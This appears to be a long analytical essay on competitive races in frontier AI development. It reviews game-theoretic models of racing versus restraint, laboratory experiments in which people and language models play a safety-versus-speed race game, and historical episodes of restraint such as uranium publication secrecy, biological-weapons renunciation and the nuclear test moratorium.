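Pham and colleagues also give the formula for more than two developers. If *k* out of *N* developers are safe in a round, each safe one earns 4/(*k* + 1.5(*N* − *k*)) − 1. With five developers who are all safe, each earns −0.2, because a fifth of current sales doesn't cover the cost of safety. The loss comes from the number of developers, not from any increase in greed or recklessness. This is close to what Shleifer said about shoe manufacturers with thin profits.

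### Watching a rival stop

In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Executives lose nothing by giving such answers, but the answers are consistent with a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others will.

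Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two firms push a technology forward until each decides to stop for good. Development risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk stays level or grows as the technology advances. Once both firms have stopped, they keep earning from what they have built. While the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does, as in case A. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops, as in case B.

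If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends in time. Past a certain point, a firm would not want to continue even if its rival had stopped. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to go on alone.

This reasoning can fail when firms can't instantly see each other stop. If news of a stop travels very slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster news removes those equilibria, but each firm would then prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

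Distrust does similar damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a fanatic that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both possible, and when it is high, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can make things worse for a while, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop, so neither wants to go first.

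Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but their model concerns a different kind of information. In it, a team that learns how strong its rivals are can tell when a gamble is worth taking. Here, a firm learns that it can safely stop when it sees its rival stop.

Stopping for good is a lot to ask of a company. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can slow down, pause and restart whenever they like. Safety research raises a capability threshold at a steady speed *g*, and the firms' top speed is 1. There is danger only while the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold. A firm's profit rises at a rate *α* with its own capability and falls at a rate *β* with its rival's. "Pacing" means, roughly, that the leader waits for the threshold to rise and lets its rival catch up, after which both advance no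 faster than the threshold.

They sum up the danger in one number, the effective hazard. It is the constant level of risk that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the real, growing risk does. What happens depends on where this number lies:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- From there up to (1 − *g*)*α*, both are equilibria, and the firms prefer pacing.
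- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.

The lowest range resembles case A and the middle one case B. The middle range, where trust decides the outcome, is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so it widens as each firm loses more from its rival's progress. In the top range, a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does. This resembles case C, but the cause is extreme danger rather than a small speed advantage. The worked game can give the same result. If the risk with two fast developers in case B were 85 per cent instead of 60, both would expect 7.5, and a developer facing a fast rival would do better to be careful and get 10.

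One of their numerical examples, from the middle range, gives an idea of how hard the incentives punish a lone attempt at restraint. A firm with a small lead slows down to the pace of safety, while its rival races on regardless. Once the rival has caught up, the firm gives up and races too. It earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That is a loss of 1.5 per cent. It is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race, but an owner with even mild scruples could bear it. (Other numbers would give other losses, and nobody has measured the real ones.)

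Faster progress in safety favours pacing, because a firm then gives up less by waiting. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. AI companies use new systems internally before releasing them, and in an extension of the theoretical model, rivals see a new system only after such a lag. The longer the lag, the bigger the lead a firm can build by cheating before anyone responds. Pacing fails at any lag when the danger is low and works at any lag when the danger is high enough. Between those levels, it lasts only if the lag is short.

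### The prize and the shared danger

Most of these models have two players. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) varies the number of firms, each of which divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

They also find that firms expect to gain from reaching AGI when there are fewer than a critical number of them, but that above this number they race even though they expect to lose. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so while others race it may as well try to win. Each firm could therefore race while sincerely wishing that nobody were building the technology.

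The effect of money also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, since part of the money goes to safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure what drives companies to race. His model has three companies and covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power goes into making models more capable. When that share is 50 per cent, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements.

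A company will accept another month of delay only if the month makes the world safe enough to be worth it. Gan calls the required reduction in danger the hurdle. (He measures danger as hazard added up over time, so a hurdle of 1 per cent means that a month's delay must lower that total by 0.01.) Under a common rule that sets one pace for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the hurdle is 0.25 per cent. For a racing company it is 8.3 per cent, which he divides as follows:

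- 0.25 comes from discounting, because a reward that arrives later is worth less.
- 0.50 comes from what he calls the hazard externality. Each company counts only a third of the danger it adds, so it demands three times the reduction that the three together would.
- 7.5 comes from the contest, because a company that arrives earlier is likelier to win the commercial prize.

The hurdle is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is the contest sensitivity (how much a month's head start improves the odds) and *π* is the prize's share of what the companies have at stake.

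The contest accounts for most of the hurdle, but its share of the risk depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the externality first. The chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent under racing and 6 per cent under the common rule. If he removes the contest first, the risk falls to 12 per cent, so the contest accounts for 91 per cent of the gap. If he removes the externality first, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent, but it drops to 44 per cent when he assumes that full speed carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75.

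Neither the contest nor the externality alone would produce anything like the actual race. The companies would put 0.33 per cent of their computing power into capability research without the contest, and 3.1 per cent without the externality. Their effects multiply because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will pursue the prize three times as hard.

Gan also works out what one company achieves by holding back alone. If it slows to the pace the common rule would set, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors likewise expect a credible promise of caution by one firm to make its rivals slow down. In both models, lone restraint has a real effect, though a much weaker one than a rule for all. But when a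 company slows only slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize is large enough and speed up if it is smaller.

Racing offsets part of the benefit of safety work in the same way. If every company had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, they would respond to the lower danger by raising the share they spend on research to 75 per cent. The risk would fall to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under a common rule with the same safety spending.

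The figure of 7.5 depends on Gan's assumption that racing companies put half their computing power into research. Gan calculates how strong the contest must be to make that worthwhile, attributing to the contest whatever discounting and the externality don't explain. If the risk at full speed were below about 12 per cent, those two factors would explain everything, because companies would put at least half their computing power into research without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, although those estimates don't assume a race at full speed. And if companies race because they have misjudged their situation, the calculation wrongly attributes the effect of that mistake to the prize.

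### Does racing prove that racing pays?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, makes this last point about the whole debate. In her essay "Let's think about slowing down AI" (2022), she questioned whether AI was an arms race at all. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares the situation to a room of chess champions who are playing fiercely although all the prizes are for checkers. Their playing chess doesn't make it a chess tournament, and companies' going fast doesn't show that going fast is in their interest.

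In her other image, each city hurries to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies drag in theirs. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. If they hold soldiers, a city is better off without a horse no matter how many its enemies have, which would be case C or close to it. Grace leaves open which it is, but she objects that people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and giving up on coordination before they have checked.

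Arbel and Tokson reach a conclusion close to case C by a different argument. They doubt that speed gives much of a lead, and they write in Lawfare that military AI has no finish line because dangerous capabilities keep accumulating. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can even make companies too slow. In its model, a first-mover advantage leads to premature releases, but a company may also hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost to itself.

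Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of a race could encourage corner-cutting and undermine cooperation even if no real race existed yet. *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2025, questions whether China was racing towards superintelligence at all. Such talk matters most in case B, where a developer should be careful if it is 60 per cent sure its rival will be careful, but not if it is 50 per cent sure. A few alarming speeches could lower its confidence enough to make it give up caution.

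*The Manhattan Trap* is about case B, with states in place of companies. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with a game in which joint restraint gives each side 10 and joint racing gives each 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and the other side gets nothing. On these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. This is why they say that verification doesn't have to be perfect. The low threshold depends on how bad they assume racing is. In case B above, where the payoffs are closer together, it was 57 per cent.

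A LessWrong post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates when a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Suppose winning is worth *W*, losing control of the AI does harm *D*, and things stay as they are if nobody builds it. Building it while the rival holds back is worse than holding back too once the chance of losing control exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 per cent. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10 per cent or more, so by their own estimates they may well be in a stag hunt.

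### What defenders of the race view answer

Some of them reject the danger, and anyone who puts the risk at 1 per cent is in case A. One commenter on the LessWrong post noted that a person who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may also value winning, or at least building it soon, almost as much as they fear disaster. That raises *W*, so they will accept a higher risk.

Others accept the danger but deny that anyone could trust an agreement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a few months' lead might be decisive, so both sides would be tempted to break out of any treaty and would fear that the other was about to. He argued that climate treaties had gone badly even though they were an easier problem. The commentator Hunter Ash adds that nuclear deterrence is not a reassuring precedent, because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack but can't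 start building an AI after its rival's AI has won. Root (2026), another RAND author, also begins *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, and in his version the two end up sabotaging each other.

The post's reply to Ash is that the badness of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, since a side whose rival has stopped is in no danger of losing. That is correct, but it answers only half of his worry. Suppose winning is worth 1, disaster is worth −9, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, and two builders are equally likely to win. If losing to the rival is worth −1, a side should hold back once it is 44 per cent sure that the other will. If losing is as bad as disaster, it needs to be 80 per cent sure. Both cases are stag hunts, but the race is much harder to escape in the second.

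Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state builds superintelligence despite seeing the danger. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it builds. A way to push the chance of China building one below 10 per cent would change its mind.

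This part of the dispute depends on whether a country could build such a system in secret. Katzke and Futerman think this would be hard at present because it would require the largest data centres, whose chips outsiders can identify. They concede that secrecy would become easier if developers learned to spread the training over many smaller sites or found methods that needed far less computing power.

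## Do people in experiments give up restraint when rivals do?

The race models assume that developers either work out which choice earns them the most or copy whoever earns the most. Experiments can test how people actually respond to a rival, though so far the participants have only been students and members of the public playing for small sums. Fernández Domingos and Han ran such an experiment using the race described above, in which unsafe work is faster but may cause the winner to lose everything it has earned.

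### A race for a two-pound prize

They recruited people through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company competing with one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe (one step forward) and Unsafe (one and a half steps), then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

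The prize of 100 points was worth £2. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk of a setback, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, recording them publicly before collecting any data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a participant's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to be related to how often that person chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk. This is surprising at 90 per cent, because two players who always choose Safe at that level earn far more than two who always choose Unsafe.

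The group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. But the researchers added this group months after recruiting the others, and 69 per cent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk, and allowed for partners' influence on each other.

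They then looked for other predictors of people's choices, and the rival's last move stood out. For a participant who had just chosen Safe and was about level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (coefficients of 0.607 and 0.640, depending on the version of the analysis). That would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent.

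Position in the race mattered too, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people respond to a rival's moves. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and misses it in another (*p* = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was not associated with more caution. The paper nevertheless takes its title from the finding that falling behind makes people reckless.

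Both findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. This makes false positives more likely, since twenty independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold have a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of producing at least one by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the effect of the rival's last move (*p* ≤ 0.002). A bigger concern is that the size of this effect depends on the analysis. In the preregistered model, which gives each pair its own baseline, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds by a factor of only 1.3 (*p* = 0.057). The rivals also chose their own moves rather than having them randomly assigned, so two players may have grown bolder together for some other reason.

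Participants who chose Safe in this game were protecting only their own prize. The experiment therefore tests whether people stay cautious under pressure to keep up, which isn't quite ethical restraint. If an Unsafe choice could also have wiped out the rival's earnings, participants might have held back more out of concern for each other, or they might have abandoned caution sooner because it no longer protected them.

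### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Pham and colleagues repeated the two-player game with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. They also trained a separate statistical model on each group's choices to predict a player's next choice from the player's last choice, the rival's last choice, the gap between them, the level of risk and the round number. The last column shows how much of the prediction came from the rival's last choice.

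| Player | Unsafe choices in first five rounds | Weight of rival's last choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move barely helped predict its own next move. Claude Sonnet 5 was much more cautious than people, yet its rival's last move predicted its choices about as well as a rival's last move predicted people's. The figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading because that model chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its rival, a copy of the same model, did the same, so the rival's last choice mostly reflected the risk level.

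People also differed from one another far more than copies of a model did. Pham and colleagues sorted all the sequences of play into eleven common patterns. They found all eleven among the human participants, but only two among Claude Opus 5's games.

Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from the least to the most willing to take risks raised the models' share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no connection with how they played. A model's restraint in this game is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave under different instructions.

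It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues report a comprehension test for a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time.

Pham and colleagues tested only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano in races between three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies. GPT-5.4-nano's rates were well above its 54 per cent in the two-player game, but the experiments weren't matched, and adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt. Pham and colleagues therefore do not claim that group size had an effect.

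Position in these larger races had no consistent effect either. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when it was last. When the prompt described a bold executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). Players who choose Unsafe more often end up in front, so the higher rate among leaders doesn't necessarily mean that leading made the model bolder.

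### People who contribute if others do

The human players' tendency to match a rival fits a well-established finding in experimental economics. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr tested for this tendency in 2001. They put participants in groups of four and gave each 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. Each token put into the project paid 0.4 to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 on it while the other three gained 1.2 in total.

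Participants stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About half gave more when the others gave more, which makes them conditional cooperators, a type that Ostrom also described. About a third gave nothing, whatever the others did. Because each participant answered for every level, this experiment could isolate the effect of other people's conduct, which the race experiment could not.

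Many of the conditional cooperators gave slightly less than the others did, which can end cooperation over time. Suppose everyone gives all 20 tokens in the first round and, in each later round, gives 80 per cent of what the others gave in the round before. By the sixth round each gives fewer than 7 tokens, although nobody has become less willing to cooperate.

The people who never contribute are a further problem for a technology race. If a third of companies behaved like them, a random group of five would include at least one 87 per cent of the time. The conditional cooperators in the group would then see someone racing from the start. (Companies are not random draws from a pool of students, so this shows only how quickly the odds mount up.)

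### Does competition itself wear down morals?

Nobody in that experiment was competing, but in 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested whether market competition makes people less moral, using laboratory mice that were due to be killed. Participants who decided alone could take €10 or save a mouse, and 46 per cent took the money. Others were paired as buyer and seller and bargained over how to split €20, knowing that any deal would kill a mouse. In these pairs, 72 per cent of the sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that market interaction tends to lower moral values.

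Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, pointed out a flaw in the comparison. People who decided alone chose once, while traders bargained for ten rounds and counted as willing to kill a mouse if they accepted a low enough price in any of them. The researchers ran a similar experiment in which participants who took the money cancelled a donation of 60 Swiss francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. This time, they tested people deciding alone and people trading, each both once and repeatedly. The table shows how many participants in each group were willing to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less.

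| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining in a market | 42% | 75% |

The market had no detectable effect, but repetition had a large one. About 60 per cent of those who decided alone ten times changed their price at least once. Of these people, 89 per cent would have cancelled the donation for 10 francs or less in their least generous round, compared with 42 per cent in their most generous round. On average, people did not become less generous from round to round, but each round was another chance to give in. A developer that reconsiders its safety promise before every release is in a similar position, since a single lapse may be enough to put a dangerous model into use.

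The dispute is not quite settled. In a later experiment that also allowed for repetition, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman found that morals declined somewhat in markets of this kind. They also cite a 2015 study by Bartling, Weber and Yao, in which Swiss consumers chose a fair product about 14 percentage points more often when deciding alone than in a market, although the gap was not significant in every analysis.

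Because results depend so much on the set-up, Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked many research teams to design their own experiment on the same question for *Competition and moral behavior* (2023). They randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to 45 of these designs, about 400 to each. In one, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved, and those in the competitive version won a bonus if they reported more than a stranger did, so lying helped them win. In another, participants competed for £10 by positioning sliders on a screen, then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

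On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by about 0.085 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from a competitive group would be less moral than one from a comparison group about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if competition had no effect. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly showed no clear average effect.

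Results differed between designs by much more than chance would explain. Competition clearly worsened behaviour in four designs and clearly improved it in one. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Huber and colleagues estimated, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A single experiment with mice or donations is therefore weak evidence about competition in general. In 26 of the designs, misconduct helped people to win, as it would in a technology race. Results from these designs did not clearly differ from those of the other 19, but there were too few designs to rule out a modest difference.

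### "Someone else would do it"

Huber and colleagues compared competition with no competition, but did not vary how well rivals behaved. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) comes closer to the problem of a developer whose rivals will carry on without it. Its markets had five buyers and five sellers, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. The first trades were profitable, but by the end a trade gave the buyer and seller only €0.20 to share.

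The markets differed in how much one person's refusal could achieve. In some, each participant could make only one trade, or only three, so anyone who refused reduced the total. In another, any participant could make all fifteen trades, so if one refused, someone else could make the trade instead. The share of participants who tried to make harmful trades for tiny gains was 16 per cent with a limit of one trade, 32 per cent with a limit of three, and 83 per cent with no limit. Without a limit, people traded about as much as they would have if they had not cared about the vaccines at all.

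Ziegler and colleagues tested whether a few unscrupulous traders had done all the damage in the unlimited market. They formed groups only from people whose concern for the donations was close to average, and told them so. These groups traded just as much, which indicates that most people gave up their restraint when others could replace them.

The excuse changed participants' behavior but not their moral judgment, since they rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all the markets. The business owners Shleifer describes also behave worse without changing their values, but they can no longer afford to behave better, whereas these traders gave up vaccines for a few cents.

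Ziegler and colleagues also changed what participants believed about the other traders. Before a late and barely profitable trade, they told some participants about an earlier session in which 8.5 traders on average had tried to make that trade, and others about a session in which nobody had. Those who heard about the busy session expected more competition and were more willing to trade. The researchers controlled who received which information, so this experiment provides better evidence than the race experiment did that people's restraint depends on what they expect of others.

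People don't always act selfishly when they can use the excuse that a competitor would step in. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) tested this excuse in several experiments and reports that its data are consistent with a clear social norm limiting the excuse's effect. An earlier version of the paper (2017) made the stronger claim that participants did not use the excuse where a norm condemned the selfish act, and that being replaceable made them more inclined to act selfishly only where no norm existed.

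That is hard to reconcile with the unlimited market, where people broke a norm they recognised. People may follow a norm more often when they face a single decision than when they watch others trade round after round, but neither experiment tested this. If clear norms do help, vague safety promises would also weaken restraint among AI developers, because people can more easily excuse themselves when nobody has stated the rule.

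### Participants and companies

These experiments support the claim that many people hold back only as long as they expect others to. Competition alone had a much smaller average effect. But all the human participants were individuals spending their own time and deciding about small sums, and a company might be more or less restrained.

The experiments may make restraint look more fragile than it is, because they left out some conditions that support restraint among companies. Participants in the race experiment were anonymous and could not talk, make promises or penalise a partner who chose Unsafe. AI developers deal with the same few rivals for years and have reputations to protect. Participants could also choose Unsafe without breaking any law, while a reckless company may have to fear lawsuits and regulators even if all its rivals are reckless too.

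Boards and investors could make restraint more fragile. A participant who chose Safe and lost gave up a £2 prize and answered to nobody. A chief executive who slows down alone may lose billions in investment, and the board can appoint someone who won't slow down. Even if half of all executives were conditional cooperators by temperament, those who kept their jobs might not be typical. A cautious board might also overrule an executive who wants to race. None of these experiments gave the players a board, so we can't tell from them which happens more often.

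Unlike participants in the race experiment, a developer often cannot see what its rivals are doing, so its restraint depends largely on what it believes they are doing. Ziegler and colleagues changed people's behaviour just by telling them what traders in an earlier session had done.

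## What happened in earlier technologies when some held back and others did not?

Scientists, governments and companies have faced the same choice as the participants in these experiments, with far more at stake. The six cases below come from physics, weapons, biology and heavy industry, and differ a good deal in how long the restraint lasted and what those who held back lost by it.

### Uranium research, 1939 and 1940

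In early 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it, a process they called fission. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction would follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share such results privately instead of publishing them. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts how close he came to achieving this.

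Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first raised the idea. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie) in Paris and, as he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, suggested that nobody should publish if uranium turned out to release neutrons. He wrote that a cable would follow if the New York physicists agreed on anything definite. No cable came for weeks, and Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own uranium experiments without mentioning secrecy. Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

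The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and had just asked their journal to delay printing it. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. He also thought that silence would put pressure on Joliot, since Columbia would know the French results without revealing its own. In this kind of race, the side that holds back keeps learning from the side that publishes but loses the credit.

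Szilard's circle also tried to protect physicists' credit for their discoveries. On 31 March they cabled Paris to propose that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to fix the date of discovery, but that the journals wait to print them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would see the manuscripts. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to join, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

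The French refused for several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team thought nuclear power was much nearer than a bomb. They needed money to develop it, and the money might go to whoever published first. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They expected the manuscripts to leak to Germany anyway. A mistaken press report, which made it look as if the Washington group had already announced the key result, also helped convince them that the secret was out.

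On 7 April the French submitted an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and *Nature* published it on 22 April. In Britain it led George Thomson to warn his government and start experiments. In Germany physicists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Both governments were soon supporting research, and the French paper may have helped to start the Soviet programme as well. As in the unilateralist's curse, any one laboratory could end the secrecy for all. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government account, dates the collapse of the secrecy effort to Joliot's refusal to take part.

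A second attempt to withhold results, in early 1940, worked. French, British and German physicists had already stopped publishing because of the war, but Americans had not. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his thesis. Fermi and Anderson then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it good for slowing neutrons down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret too, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request. German physicists measured carbon later that year and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never had enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

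In June two Berkeley physicists, who had missed the connection with fission, published the first step towards making plutonium. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, took the opportunity to write to journal editors, who agreed to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled what American physicists published on the subject, without government involvement.

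By then German troops had overrun France. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit's plan to delay publication also relied less on individual conscience. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal, so a physicist who wanted to publish anyway had few other options. Authors would eventually get their original date and public thanks. Szilard had even proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications. The restraint lasted until official wartime secrecy replaced it, but it covered only publishing, and several of the same physicists went on to build the bomb.

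### Biological weapons

*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) reports that both the United States and the Soviet Union had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. In November 1969, President Nixon gave up the American weapons unilaterally and unconditionally. Three years later, both countries signed a convention that banned the development and production of such weapons but did not provide for inspections.

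Conscience was at most one of Nixon's motives for giving up biological weapons. His government was under heavy criticism for spraying toxic herbicides in Vietnam. *Biological warfare*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, also finds it plausible that American planners feared hostile poorer countries would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb." Secret field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale, but on this reading, Nixon wanted other governments to believe the weapons were hardly worth having.

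The Soviet Union was one of the three official custodians of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it secretly broke the treaty and expanded its weapons research, as Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand*. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, only after one of its scientists defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

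The United States lost nothing obvious. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it kept its defensive research. The Soviet government could not threaten anyone with weapons that it denied having, so it got little political use out of them. American leaders thought they were in case C of the worked game, where holding back is best whatever the rival does. They were also lucky, because Soviet scientists worked on smallpox and antibiotic-resistant germs, and in a war the United States might have suffered badly from not knowing what it faced.

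The renunciation did not persuade the Soviet side that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their sites in late 1991. Without inspections, a country that kept its word had no way to prove it. It is difficult to say whether the belief that the Americans were cheating drove the Soviet programme or merely helped its staff to justify their work.

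### Nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The moratorium was conditional, since each government was ready to resume testing if another did. The talks stalled over inspections. Small underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors. The Soviet government feared spying, and according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, it had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver.

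The U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that when Kennedy took office in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Department of Defense wanted to end the moratorium on nuclear testing because they believed it delayed weapons development and endangered national security. Kennedy, who had campaigned against testing, and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had misgivings. The National Security Archive (2003) notes similar pressure on the Soviet side. France, which had never joined the moratorium, had already exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

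The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961. It carried out dozens of tests in about two months, including one of around 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. A series that large takes long preparation, which must have begun while the moratorium still held. Kennedy ordered underground tests four days after the first Soviet explosion, and American tests in the atmosphere followed in 1962, although he had pledged not to resume them. He then told the public that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

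The Soviet military gained some months of data by testing first. The United States still had several times as many warheads, so the surprise didn't change who was ahead, but it discredited informal promises for years.

In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed avoiding the dispute over inspections by banning only tests in the atmosphere, which other countries can detect from outside. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, the Soviet government, which had just restarted such tests, insisted on a complete ban or nothing. It changed its mind after the Cuban missile crisis. *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a short history, also credits public alarm about fallout. In the summer of 1963 the three governments agreed in less than a month to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

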